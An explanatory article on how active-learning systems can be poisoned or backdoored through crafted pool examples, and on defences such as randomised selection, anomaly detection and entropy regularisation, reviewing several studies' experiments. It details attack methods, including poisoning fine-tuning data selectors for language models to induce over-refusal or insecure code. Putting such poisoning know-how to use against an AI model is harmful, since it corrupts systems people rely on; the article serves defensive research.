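# Defending active learning against data poisoning: entropy regularisation, anomaly detection and randomised selection

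## How active learning works and how it can be poisoned

Active learning is a way to train a machine-learning model when unlabelled data are plentiful and labels are expensive. Developers let the current model pick the examples that a person should label next, rather than labelling all the data or a random sample. They then train the model on the new labels and repeat the process. The savings can be large when labelling takes expert time. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) cites an estimate that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech.

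The same feature creates a security problem. Unlabelled data often come from outside sources, such as users, the web or sensors in the field. Anyone who can add to these data can design examples that the model is likely to select and then train on. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (August 2025), Zhi, Wang and colleagues built an attack of this kind and, in the discussion section, proposed three defences together. These were entropy regularisation, which changes training to discourage overconfident predictions; anomaly detection on the examples that the learner has selected; and randomising the selection rule or combining several rules. The proposal is two sentences long, and they did not test any of the defences.

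### The loop

The learner starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples. Each round then goes through the same steps:

1. The current model predicts class probabilities for every example in the pool, and an acquisition function (also called the selection rule) turns each prediction into a score.
2. The learner selects the example, or the group of examples, with the best score.
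3. A labeller, the "oracle" of the technical papers, supplies the correct class.
4. The new labels join the labelled set and the model trains again.

Rounds continue until the labelling budget runs out or the model is good enough. In a demonstration by Settles, a classifier learned to distinguish baseball posts from hockey posts. After 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy when it picked its own examples and 73% with randomly chosen examples.

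*From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with large language models, covers set-ups in which a model supplies the labels, alone or alongside people. Attack papers mostly assume that a human labels the data correctly, but this assumption is less safe when a model does the labelling.

A learner with a pool can rank all the candidates before it chooses. In stream-based active learning, examples arrive one at a time and the learner must decide immediately whether to request a label. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) points out that an observation that goes by without a label generally cannot get one later. The learner usually decides by applying a threshold to the example's score. Settles also describes a softer version, from 1995, in which the learner decides at random, with a higher probability of requesting a label for more informative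 examples.

An attacker's poisoned example must outrank clean ones to be selected from a pool, but if it fails in one round, it stays there and is ranked again in the next. In a stream, the example is considered only once and only has to score above a threshold.

Learners also differ in how many examples they select at a time. In *Adversarial Learning* (2017), Miller, Hu and colleagues retrained a linear classifier after every label. That is slow for a large model, so many systems select examples in batches. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), which compares strategies for classifying documents, uses 100 documents per round. According to Settles, taking the top-scoring examples as a batch often works badly because they may be near-copies of each other. It also lets more poisoned examples be labelled before the model is updated. If forty poisoned examples top the ranking,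 a one-at-a-time learner retrains after the first and rescores the other thirty-nine, while a learner with batches of 100 has all forty labelled before it retrains.

### Three measures of uncertainty

The most common selection rules pick the examples on which the model's predictions are least certain, which is called uncertainty sampling. Three measures of uncertainty are standard, and they still appear in recent work such as *TypiCore* (2026), on time-series data. Below, p₁, …, p_K are the probabilities that the model gives to the K possible classes of an example x, p_top is the largest of them and p_next is the second largest.

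- **Entropy:** H(x) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K). The learner selects the example with the highest value.
- **Margin:** M(x) = p_top − p_next. The learner selects the example with the lowest value.
- **Least confidence:** L(x) = 1 − p_top. The learner selects the example with the highest value.

Suppose a model with three classes makes the following predictions for three examples. The probabilities are invented, and the entropies use natural logarithms.

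| Example | Probabilities | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.040 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.49, 0.48, 0.03 | 0.807 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 1.010 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

For A, each of the three entropy terms is about 0.3466, for a total of 1.040. The margin is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the least-confidence score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. A learner that can request only one label would choose A under entropy, B under margin and C under least confidence. Entropy uses the whole distribution, so B scores low because the model assigns almost no probability to one class. Margin uses only the two highest probabilities, and least confidence uses only the highest.

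With only two classes, all three measures select the same example, the one whose probability is closest to 0.5. With more classes, no measure is always best, and Settles reports mixed results from comparisons on real tasks.

A defence that switches between measures protects the learner only if the measures rank the attacker's examples differently. A, B and C were chosen to make the rankings differ, but in practice entropy and least confidence can agree closely. When Zhi and colleagues tuned poison to have high entropy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a least-confidence learner selected even more of it than an entropy learner did, though a margin learner selected far less.

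Other selection rules use criteria besides a single model's uncertainty. Diversity-based rules select examples that differ from those already labelled, or that together cover the pool. Committee-based rules use several models trained on the same labels and select the examples on which those models disagree most. Zhi and colleagues attacked only uncertainty-based rules, but they suspect that diversity-based rules are vulnerable too, though to poison built on different criteria.

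### Poisoning, backdoors and clean labels

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Some attackers just want the model to perform badly overall, which the victim can usually spot because accuracy drops.

A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples. The trained model then assigns any input that carries the trigger to a class the attacker chose, but handles ordinary inputs as before. The trigger may be too faint to see, or it may be visible but innocent-looking, such as glasses on a face, an example given in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019).

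Early backdoor attacks combined a trigger with false labels, whereas a clean-label attack uses a trigger with correct labels. For example, an attacker who wants the model to classify triggered images as ships can overlay a faint wave pattern on real photographs of ships and add them to the pool. The labeller correctly labels them as ships. During training, the model can learn to treat the pattern as another sign of a ship, and it may then classify a photograph of a truck with the same pattern as a ship. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but regards them as the more realistic threat. They are the natural case for active learning because the attacker does not control the labeller.

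### Why poison must first be selected

In ordinary training, the model learns from every poisoned example in the dataset. In active learning, a poisoned example in the pool causes harm only if the learner selects it and training on it then changes the model as the attacker intended. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) concludes that active learners are harder to poison than conventional ones because the attacker has to achieve both.

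That is true of the individual example, but an attacker who does manage to steer selection gets something back. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the pool, b the share of the pool that the learner can afford to label, and s the poison selection rate, meaning the share of the poisoned examples that the learner selects. The poisoned share of the newly labelled data is then

ρ × s / b.

Under random selection, s is about equal to b, so the new training data contain about the same proportion of poison as the pool. Suppose the pool has 10,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, and the budget is 1,000 labels, proportions that Zhi and colleagues also use. Random selection picks about 5 of the poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the new labels. If a learner selects 45 of them, they make up 4.5% of the new labels, nine times as much. Poison can be more concentrated when the budget is smaller, and people use active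 learning because their budgets are small.

However, selecting poisoned examples does not guarantee harm. In one experiment by Zhi and colleagues, the model assigned only about 10% of test inputs containing the trigger pattern to the attacker's class (the attack success rate), even when the researchers forced every poisoned example into the first round. With ten classes, that is roughly the rate expected without a backdoor.

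### Where the three defences act

Randomised acquisition changes how examples are selected, with the aim of bringing s down towards b. Purely random selection does this but loses the labelling savings of active learning, so practical proposals mix random selection with uncertainty sampling or choose at random among several selection rules. Splitting the places between chance and uncertainty cuts the selection rate sharply only when fewer places are filled by uncertainty than there are poisoned examples competing for them. In the example above, suppose that the learner fills 500 of its 1,000 places at random and 500 by uncertainty. If the 50 poisoned examples stay at the top of the uncertainty ranking, all of them are still selected.

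Anomaly detection inspects the examples the learner has selected and removes suspicious ones before the model trains on them. It can run before labelling, which saves the labeller's time, or afterwards, when it can also check the labels. Either way, it examines far fewer examples than the whole pool contains.

The clean examples that active learning selects are unusual too, because a selection rule favours whatever the current model handles badly. Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) warn in *Double-Cross Attacks* that samples that look anomalous often carry the novelty a model needs. A filter strict enough to catch carefully made poison may therefore discard much of the useful data that the labelling budget was meant for.

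Entropy regularisation adds a penalty on very confident predictions to the training loss of the model whose scores determine selection. Zhi and colleagues say it is meant to reduce overconfidence but do not explain how that would keep poison out. One plausible mechanism is that a less confident model would leave more clean examples in contention for selection. An overconfident model gives almost zero entropy to most clean examples, so a crafted example with even moderate entropy ranks at the top.

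Entropy regularisation can reduce the selection of poison from a pool only if it changes the order of the examples' uncertainty scores, because a pool-based learner uses only that order. With two classes, pulling every probability towards 0.5 without changing the order leaves the selected set unchanged. A stream-based learner with a fixed threshold would do worse, since it would select more examples, including poisoned ones. Regularisation might also change how strongly the model learns from the poison that is selected, but that is a separate effect and needs its own evidence.

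### What an attacker may know and do

How well any of this works depends on the attacker. The table lists the kinds of knowledge that matter most for steering selection.

| What the attacker knows | What it makes possible | Who assumes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Computing the exact score of an example before placing it in the pool | Zhi and colleagues |
| Confidence scores returned to queries | Computing the uncertainty of an example without access to the model's internals | Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues |
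| Predicted labels only | A rough guess: an example that the model gets wrong is probably one it is unsure about | Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, in a harder variant |
| The feature extractor | Making many different examples look identical to the part of the model that classifies them | Müller and Böttinger |
| The selection rule | Tuning examples to the measure that the learner uses | Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, together with confidence scores |

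Researchers often classify attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box according to what the attacker is assumed to know, but they define these terms differently. A black-box attacker in the NIST taxonomy may be able to see confidence scores, while Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use the term for an attacker who sees only predicted labels. It is safer to state what the attacker knows.

Zhi and colleagues found that their attack did no better than random selection when they crafted the poison on a different model from the one under attack. Keeping the model's parameters secret may therefore hinder that attack, but Müller and Böttinger's attacker needs to know only the feature extractor, a large network that someone else has already trained and often published. Many systems place a small classifier on top of such an extractor. The attacker alters images of different classes until the extractor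 gives them all the same output, so they have identical features but conflicting labels, even though each label is correct. The classifier is unsure about these images, so the learner selects them, but the classifier cannot learn to tell them apart.

Some assumptions in this literature are hard to defend. In 2017, Miller and colleagues criticised an earlier attack on active learning for assuming that the attacker knew the exact classifier after every round of labelling. An outsider would have to learn this by probing the system intensively in the short gaps between labels. The attack also assumed that the attacker knew the true distribution of the data, which even the defender never knows.

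The attacker may also know about the defence and design the poison around its filter or selection rule. In their 2019 review, Miller and colleagues report that such adaptive attackers have beaten quite a few defences that looked sound against fixed attacks. They also argue against habitually assuming the worst, because an attacker is less likely to have full knowledge of a detector than of the classifier it protects. That may be true of a private filter, but it is less likely to be true of a published method with default settings.

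The attacks considered here all require the attacker to add examples to the pool, or to alter examples on their way into it. Zhi and colleagues and Müller and Böttinger both rule out attackers who can corrupt labels. Such an attacker would hardly need crafted examples, because a false label can do damage on whatever example the learner selects, and randomising the selection would then do little to help the defender. Miller and colleagues suspected that the earlier attack they criticised worked only because the labeller made mistakes near the boundary between classes. In their own experiments the labels were correct, and the attacker could still lower the classifier's accuracy.

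## Attack experiments that show what a defence must stop

Zhi and colleagues proposed their three defences without testing them, but their attack experiments partly make up for this. They ran one attack against learners with different selection rules, including one that picked at random, and recorded how much poison each learner selected and how well the backdoor worked afterwards. These results, along with other researchers' experiments on poison selection and backdoor success, give an idea of how much a defence has to achieve.

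### Poison tuned to the selection rule

The experiments simulate a classifier that is already in use when the incoming data change. Zhi and colleagues trained a network on each of three standard image sets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). They built the pool by distorting each test image until the network got it wrong. The learner then adapted to the distorted images over ten rounds, labelling 1% of the pool in each.

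The attacker could read the network's parameters before selection began and could alter 0.5% or 1% of the images on their way into the pool, but could not change the labels. The researchers compared two triggers: SIG, a faint wave pattern across the whole image, and CL, a small, hard-to-see patch. They started with images of the target class that the network was already unsure about, then used an automated search to adjust each poisoned image and raise its entropy further. The results are averages over all ten classes, each used in turn as the target.

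The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with the SIG trigger, 0.5% of the pool poisoned and 15 search steps. The fourth column is calculated as ρ × s / b; the other figures are measurements.

| Selection rule | Poison selected in round 1 | Poison selected by round 10 | Poisoned share of new labels | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 89.4% | 89.4% | 4.5% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
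| Least confidence | 95.8% | 95.8% | 4.8% | 48.2% | 56.6% |
| Margin | 32.4% | 35.5% | 1.8% | 30.0% | 57.2% |
| Random | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 16.4% | 57.8% |

When the researchers forced every poisoned image into the first round, attack success was 46.0%. The attack therefore worked about as well against the entropy and least-confidence learners as it would have with no selection step.

These two learners selected nearly all of their poisoned images in the first round. The pool held 10,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, and each round labelled 100. Going by the published rates, about 45 of the first 100 images the entropy learner selected were poisoned, rising to about 73 when 1% of the pool was poisoned. A clean-label attacker can only use images of the target class, so all of these would receive the same label, whereas a class in this pool would normally supply about ten images per hundred.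 Counting the labels in the first batch might therefore have exposed the attack, though Zhi and colleagues did not test this. An attacker could avoid this check by adding fewer images, and a batch dominated by one class is not proof of poisoning, because uncertainty sampling also favours difficult classes.

Later rounds added almost nothing. Zhi and colleagues think this is because the first retraining moves the model's decision boundaries, so images tuned to the old model may no longer be uncertain for the new one. If so, choosing the first batch at random and using uncertainty only from the second round might protect a learner. But the model had also just trained on some 45 poisoned images, and may have become confident about the remaining poisoned images because they were similar. In that case, the poison might still rank as most uncertain after a first batch of mostly clean images. The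 experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The search accounts for only part of the attack's success. Without it, the entropy learner still selected 29.1% of the poison and attack success reached 29.7%, roughly halfway between the results for random selection and for fully tuned poison, because the attacker started from images that were already hard for the model. Five search steps produced nearly all of the remaining gain.

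Selection and harm rose together across rules and rounds, with a correlation of 0.698. The labels of the two measures appear to be swapped in the appendix table behind this number, but this doesn't affect the correlation. The p-value (below 0.001) is less reliable because ten successive rounds of the same run are not independent observations.

### Other selection rules as stand-ins for a defence

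Margin selection resisted this attack much better than entropy selection did. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same trigger and dose, the margin learner selected 11.8% of the poison, compared with 9.4% for the random learner and 86.2% for the entropy learner. This is probably because many of the tuned images were like example A in the earlier table, which ranks first on entropy but last on margin.

This result supports making the selection rule hard to predict, for example by switching between entropy and margin. It does not show that margin selection is safe, because Zhi and colleagues did not test poison tuned to margins. Their search maximised entropy, but it could use any uncertainty score, and an attacker who knew that the learner used margins would presumably tune for them.

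It also shows that attack success falls proportionally less than the number of poisoned images selected. On CIFAR-10, switching from entropy to margin selection cut the number of poisoned images among the 1,000 newly labelled ones from about 45 to about 18, a fall of 60%. Attack success fell from 43.7% to 30.0%, only half of the gap between entropy and random selection.

Random selection had the lowest attack success and, on CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy, with 57.8% on the clean distorted images against 55.2% for entropy. That accuracy may depend on the pool, which contained only images that the network had misclassified, so even a random draw consisted entirely of hard examples. In an ordinary pool, the model already handles most images well, and a random learner would use most of its labels on those. Even with this kind of pool, random selection was not the most accurate method on the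 other two datasets. On Fashion-MNIST it scored 50.1%, 2.4 points below entropy, and on SVHN it tied with entropy at 62.1% but trailed margin by 1.4 points.

### How little poison is enough

On SVHN, random selection did not stop the attack. With the SIG trigger and 1% of the pool poisoned, the random learner selected about a tenth of the poisoned images, so about 1% of its new labels were poisoned. The attack succeeded 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 94% when every poisoned image was in the first round. On CIFAR-10, the same trigger and poisoning rate gave a success rate of only 20% to 24% under random selection. Zhi and colleagues used a different network for each dataset, so it is unclear whether the images or the network explain the difference. At best, randomised acquisition reduces the poisoned share of the labels to the share in the pool. When that share is enough for the attack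 to succeed, as it was here, a defender has to remove the poison after selection or weaken what the model learns from it.

The results for random selection also vary a lot. With 0.5% poisoned, the SVHN runs at the four settings of the search gave 74.0%, 51.1%, 65.7% and 64.6%. A random learner ignores entropy, so the search should hardly affect it, and much of this spread probably comes from which few poisoned images were drawn. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes a much larger effect of this kind in fine-tuning a language model without active learning. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples carried the trigger. The number of poisoned examples that get past a defence is therefore only a rough guide to the damage.

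Two reporting errors affect the SVHN evidence. First, the appendix tables of selection rates for the two triggers at 0.5% poisoning are identical, so at least one must be wrong. The numbers fit SIG better. At 1% poisoning and without the search, the entropy learner picked 44% of the SIG poison in the first round and none of the CL poison. The duplicated table lists 85% at half that poisoning rate, which is almost the same number of images as the 44% for SIG. Second, a chart in which CL never gets above about 10% attack success is described in the text as a CIFAR-10 result but captioned as SVHN, and the appendix figures match the caption. On CIFAR-10, CL was a weaker trigger than SIG but still reached 34% attack success under entropy selection with 1% poisoned, against 12% under random selection.

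*Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, focuses on what happens once poison is in the selected batch. In most of the experiments, the attacker adds the trigger to images the learner has already selected. This takes more access than most attackers have, but it isolates the poison's effect after selection. The learners used least-confidence selection on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10, for up to 15 rounds.

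In the first set of experiments, the attacker also falsified the labels of the poisoned images. With 15 poisoned images in each batch of 1,500, attack success was 94% to 97% for a small network on MNIST and 11% to 21% on CIFAR-10. Attack success usually rose fastest in the first five to ten rounds and then levelled off, so Mendez recommends concentrating defences on the early rounds. The attack by Zhi and colleagues also supports early defence, because its poison was selected early or hardly at all.

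In the thesis, poisoning the images in a selected batch that the model was most certain about did far more damage than poisoning the least certain ones. For a larger network on CIFAR-10 with 5% of each batch poisoned, attack success was 81% with the most certain images and 7% with the least certain. If it held up, this result would be encouraging for defenders, because attackers need uncertain images to be selected and so might have to settle for weak ones. However, the network with 81% attack success also lost 32 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, and the equivalent network on traffic signs lost 66. A model that has broken down and assigns many inputs to one class can show high attack success without having learned a proper backdoor. The attack also relied on false labels, and the relationship may be different with correct labels, because highly uncertain images with the SIG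 trigger worked well in the experiments by Zhi and colleagues.

When Mendez kept the labels correct, a shortage of suitable images limited the attack. The attacker could poison only images of the target class that the learner had already selected, and with 43 kinds of traffic sign, each batch contained few of them. On traffic signs, attack success for the small network was between 15% and 44% with triggers covering the whole image, compared with 81% to 92% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

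The last experiment in the thesis compared poisoning before and after selection. The attacker added triggers either to a random 1% or 5% of the whole pool or to the same percentage of each selected batch, and in neither case tuned the images to attract selection. Poisoning after selection worked better in all 12 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, with 1% poisoned and a trigger that slightly warps the image, the attack success rate was 89% when poisoning came after selection and 51% when it came before.

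Random selection would have given the two arms roughly the same number of poisoned training images, about 225 on CIFAR-10. The gap therefore suggests that uncertainty sampling skipped much of the untuned poison or selected it late, though Mendez does not report the selection rates needed to confirm this. The experiment was also a mild test of whether selection obstructs poisoning. The learner labelled 1,500 images in each of 15 rounds, which covered 47% of the CIFAR-10 pool and 73% of the traffic-sign pool, and a learner with a budget that large will select much of any poison.

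Mendez, who ran no defence, describes the loss of clean accuracy in this experiment as low, but the thesis's own figures for traffic signs show losses of 16 to 32 points when the attacker poisoned the pool and 9 to 14 when the attacker poisoned the selected batches. Ordinary accuracy monitoring would catch losses that large. In two other tables, the results for triggers that grow stronger over the rounds are copies of those for full-strength triggers, so the thesis's comparison between the two is unreliable.

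### Attackers who do not have the model

The figures above from Zhi and colleagues all assume an attacker who can read the model's parameters. When Zhi and colleagues built the poison on a different model, the attack lost its advantage over random selection, even if the models differed only in their random starting weights. Standard techniques for making attacks transfer did not help. They explain that the images with the highest entropy differ from model to model, even when the models perform similarly.

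If that holds generally, a defender could remove this attack's advantage in selection by scoring the pool with a private model, perhaps one retrained from a fresh random start. That would take some computation but no labels. However, the evidence is thin, consisting of one paragraph without figures in the discussion section, and it concerns only one way of making poison likely to be selected. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked a commercial service whose model they could not inspect, as a later section describes.

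The attacker in the study by Müller and Böttinger knows only the published feature extractor, not the classifier or the selection rule, and uses the extractor to give examples of different classes identical features. The experiments froze the extractor's weights and trained only a small "head" of one or two layers on top of it. The learner started with 20 clean labels and requested labels for 500 more examples, selected by entropy from a pool that contained 500 poisoned ones. The datasets were STL (photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-10 and short recordings of spoken commands.

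| Dataset | Layers in the head | Poison selected | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 1 | 100% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| STL | 2 | 86% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 100% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| Spoken commands | 2 | 99.8% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Random selection would have picked 12.6% of the poison on STL and less than 2% on the other two datasets. The attack was meant to ruin the model's accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. The victim would notice only after paying for the labels.

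The two-layer head did much better on STL, where accuracy fell to 70% rather than 35%, but it is unclear how much of that is due to the extra layer. A learner that selects all 500 poisoned examples uses up its budget and has only its 20 original clean labels. The two-layer learner selected 430 poisoned examples and about 70 clean ones, which may explain much of its advantage. Müller and Böttinger do not report the accuracy of a model trained on the 20 clean labels alone, so the harm from contradictory examples cannot be separated from the harm of a wasted budget. On the spoken commands, where the two-layer head selected almost only poisoned examples, the extra layer gave no protection.

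For a defender, this attack differs from the previous one in almost every respect. Margin selection would probably not help, because the classifier gives every colliding example the same output and the conflicting labels push that output towards a tie. Entropy regularisation would not remove this uncertainty either, because the classifier cannot tell the examples apart by their features. Counting labels would also fail, because the attacker balances the classes. However, anyone who inspects the extractor's output should easily find hundreds of examples with nearly identical features, and a selection rule that requires diverse features would be unlikely to pick more than a few of them. These are inferences from how the attack works, and an attacker who expected such a check could spread the poison over several points.

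Müller and Böttinger did try one defence, which was to train the feature extractor together with the head. The extractor then learns from the poisoned examples to tell them apart, and the attack had no effect, though the paper gives no figures for this. They still regard the defence as unsatisfactory. Training a large extractor takes many labelled examples, which an active learner lacks at the start, so the attacker is unhindered in the early rounds. It also takes far more computation than training a small head. On a few hundred examples, a network like theirs, with more than 25 million weights, may memorise the data.

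They tested the defence only on poison made for the frozen extractor, and an attacker who expected retraining might do better. There is also no reason to expect the defence to stop a backdoor, because the learners that Zhi and colleagues attacked kept training in every round and learned the trigger in the process.

Real attackers may also have less freedom to tune their poison than these image experiments suggest. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied malware classifiers in a setup close to active learning. A second model, the drift detector, selects the files that differ most from the training data, analysts inspect them, and the classifier retrains on unusual files. The attacker plants a trigger in harmless, correctly labelled software and has to work from substitute models trained on a tenth of the victim's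 original training data.

The attacker must alter programs without breaking them, and in one of the two datasets Yang and colleagues used, only 17 of 2,381 features could be altered safely. The attacker also faces conflicting demands, because the poisoned files have to look unusual enough to be selected for training, while the malware that later carries the trigger has to look ordinary enough to escape inspection. Yang and colleagues found cases where an attack that fooled the classifier worked poorly against the drift detector. They assumed that every file added for retraining came from the attacker, so their experiments do not measure how hard it is to get poison selected among clean files.

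In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of poison built to be selected. They attacked the automatic selectors that companies use to choose fine-tuning data for language models from outside suppliers. The selection problem is the same as in active learning, although this is not active learning because the examples arrive with their answers and no labeller is involved. A malicious supplier writes several versions of each harmful example, scores them with a copy of the selector and submits the highest-scoring one. Many selectors are published methods, so a copy is easier to obtain than the current state of a private active learner.

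Ren and colleagues measure how many times more concentrated the poison is after selection than before (s / b in the earlier notation, about 9 for the entropy learner in the first table). With a selector that favours difficult examples, this factor rose from 1.2 to 6.1 once the supplier adapted the examples, and the fine-tuned model went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing 94% of them. A selector that scores quality kept the same kind of poison slightly below its original share, and refusals stayed at 1%. The results reversed for examples containing insecure code, which the quality selector concentrated by a factor of 6.7 and the difficulty selector never picked. Switching selectors is therefore no solution when the defender does not know the attacker's goal. Ren and colleagues instead flagged suppliers whose examples were selected suspiciously often and kept only examples that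 two dissimilar selectors both ranked highly, which removed the insecure-code poison completely.

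## Trials of randomised and mixed selection rules

Concern about crafted examples in the pool goes back at least to *Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014). Miller and colleagues argued that security systems need active learning more than most, because attackers keep changing their behaviour and defenders need fresh labels to keep up. They also warned that active learning has its own weaknesses. Their example attack was on a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of each class. Each round, the attacker considered examples near the current boundary, where uncertainty sampling selects examples first, and added the one whose label would lower accuracy the most.

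A separate group, David Miller and colleagues, criticised this earlier attack in 2017. On their reading, the labels on the attacker's examples followed neither the best possible boundary nor the true odds of each class, so they suspected that the attack needed a labeller who makes mistakes. The learner still gains accurate information about where the boundary belongs from a correct label on a strange example, whereas wrong labels can push the boundary the wrong way every time. In their 2019 review, they accept the assumption of labelling mistakes for unreliable or insider labellers. They tested a partly random selection rule against their own attack, which needs no such mistakes.

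### A mixed rule on two small problems

David Miller and colleagues tested a linear support vector machine on two tasks. The easier one had two features. Each class followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, one centred at (2, 0) and the other at (−2, 0), so the best boundary was the vertical line halfway between them. The harder task was to tell fives from sixes in the MNIST handwritten digits, using all 784 pixels. Both tasks began with 105 examples per class. The learner had labels for ten examples per class, five for training and five for converting the classifier's output into probabilities. The other 190 examples formed the pool.

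The attacker knew the labelled data, the pool and the current boundary. In each round, the attacker moved a copy of every example straight onto the boundary, worked out which copy would be least useful to the learner and added that one to the pool. A learner that picks the example nearest to the boundary always picks this copy, because its distance is zero.

The defence randomly chooses a selection rule before each label. With probability p, the learner uses maximum expected utility (or, in another version, random selection), and otherwise it uses uncertainty sampling. The researchers kept some uncertainty sampling because it is good at finding classes that nobody has labelled yet.

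Maximum expected utility selects the example whose label should improve the classifier most. Let P be the current model's probabilities, P′ the probabilities after retraining with example x labelled y, and N the total number of examples. The expected utility of x is

U(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) × (1/N) × [ Σ_labelled P′(y_j | x_j) + Σ_unlabelled Σ_k P(k | x_j) P′(k | x_j) ].

The learner works this out as follows:

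1. It takes a candidate x, assumes a label y and retrains.
2. For every labelled example, now including x, it notes the probability that the retrained model gives to the known label.
3. For every other example, it does the same with the current model's probabilities standing in for the missing label.
4. It averages these numbers, repeats the process for the other possible labels of x, and weights each result by how likely that label is.

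The candidate with the highest U gets the next label. With 190 candidates and two classes, a straightforward version retrains the classifier 380 times to choose one example. With 10,000 candidates and ten classes, it would take 100,000 retrainings, which is impractical for a neural network without shortcuts.

The researchers averaged ten trials and plotted test error against the number of labels. They describe the curves as follows.

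| Selection rule | Gaussian task, with attack | Digits, no attack | Digits, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only (p = 0) | Worse for the first 15 labels, then recovers | Best | Worst |
| Mixed, p from 0.25 to 0.75 | Improves as p rises | Little difference between values of p | Improves as p rises; error falls fast and steadily at 0.75 |
| Expected utility only (p = 1) | Fastest start, but a worse final boundary | Fastest start, but a worse final boundary | Fastest start, but a worse final boundary |
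| Random | Resists the attack, but ends less accurate than the mixtures | Poor | Good |

On the Gaussian task, the attack only delayed learning. Once the boundary was nearly right, further examples placed on it may even have helped refine it. The delay was much longer on the digits.

Expected utility on its own did badly in the long run because it chose most of its examples from one class. The formula may be another reason. If the current model gives an unlabelled example a probability of 0.5 for each class, that example contributes 0.5 to the sum whatever the retrained model predicts. Resolving the model's most uncertain cases therefore does not raise the sum.

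These results favour mixing, but they are less general than they look. The reported mixtures combine uncertainty with expected utility, and the attacker always injected the candidate with the lowest expected utility, a criterion that David Miller and colleagues themselves call the antithesis of the defender's. Some of the improvement as p rose may therefore come from this opposition rather than from chance, although the good performance of purely random selection suggests that chance helps too. The attacker also kept aiming at the boundary whatever the value of p. An attacker who knew about the mixture could look for examples whose usefulness the formula overrates, but the study did not test this.

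Ten trials are also few for comparing learning curves. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024), which covers nine datasets, shows that other studies have produced misleading results by using too few runs. The gap between the best and worst rules on the digits is probably real, but the ordering of neighbouring values of p is less certain.

The phrase "no labelling errors" also makes the labels on the digit task sound more natural than they were. Some of the attacker's images were a five and a six on top of each other, and a second support vector machine, trained on the entire dataset, assigned their labels. A person might have refused to label them. David Miller and colleagues note elsewhere in the same paper that human labellers can reject examples they cannot classify with confidence.

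### From single labels to batches

In these experiments, the attacker added one example per round and the learner labelled one. Uncertainty sampling therefore selected a poisoned example each time it was used, and expected utility presumably selected a clean one. If so, about 1 − p of the newly labelled examples were poisoned, which is still a quarter at p = 0.75. The classifier learned well anyway, probably because unusual examples do limited harm to a linear model when they are correctly labelled. A backdoor attack can succeed with far less poison. Zhi and colleagues found that about 1% was enough on SVHN, even under random selection.

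Purely random selection also gets weaker over time against an attacker who keeps adding examples, because the poisoned examples it doesn't select accumulate in the pool. Suppose the pool starts with 190 examples, and in each round the attacker adds one and the learner labels one. After 50 rounds, about 44 of the 190 examples in the pool would be poisoned, and the learner would have labelled about six poisoned examples.

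When the learner selects examples in batches, mixing in random selection no longer reduces the number of poisoned examples selected in proportion to p. The experiments by Zhi and colleagues used a pool of 10,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, and 100 labels per round. If the poisoned examples outrank all the clean ones, a learner that picks half of each batch at random still selects all 50 in the first round, because the other 50 places go to the highest-ranked examples.

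Selecting fewer examples by uncertainty may just spread the poison over more rounds. If a fraction p of each batch of B examples is chosen at random, uncertainty selection can still admit up to R × (1 − p) × B poisoned examples over R rounds. With B = 100, limiting this to 25 of the 50 poisoned examples over ten rounds would require p to be at least 0.975, which makes selection almost entirely random.

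The following table compares several better ways to randomise selection, using the same pool over ten rounds. The numbers are calculated averages, not experimental results, and the calculations assume that any poisoned example left in the pool keeps its high score.

| How the learner selects 100 examples per round | Poison selected in round 1 | Poison selected by round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 50 | 50 |
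| Half of the places at random | 50 | 50 |
| 95% of the places at random | 5 | 50 |
| A coin toss each round between a random batch and an uncertain one | 25 | 50 |
| The most uncertain from a fresh random tenth of the pool | 5 | 33 |
| The most uncertain from one random fifth, drawn at the start and kept | 10 | 10 |
| At random, with probability proportional to entropy | 2 | 19 |
| Purely at random | 0.5 | 5 |

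The "by round 10" column is close to a worst case. If retraining makes leftover poison less effective, as Zhi and colleagues suspect, any design that reduces the poison in the first batch would do better than these totals indicate.

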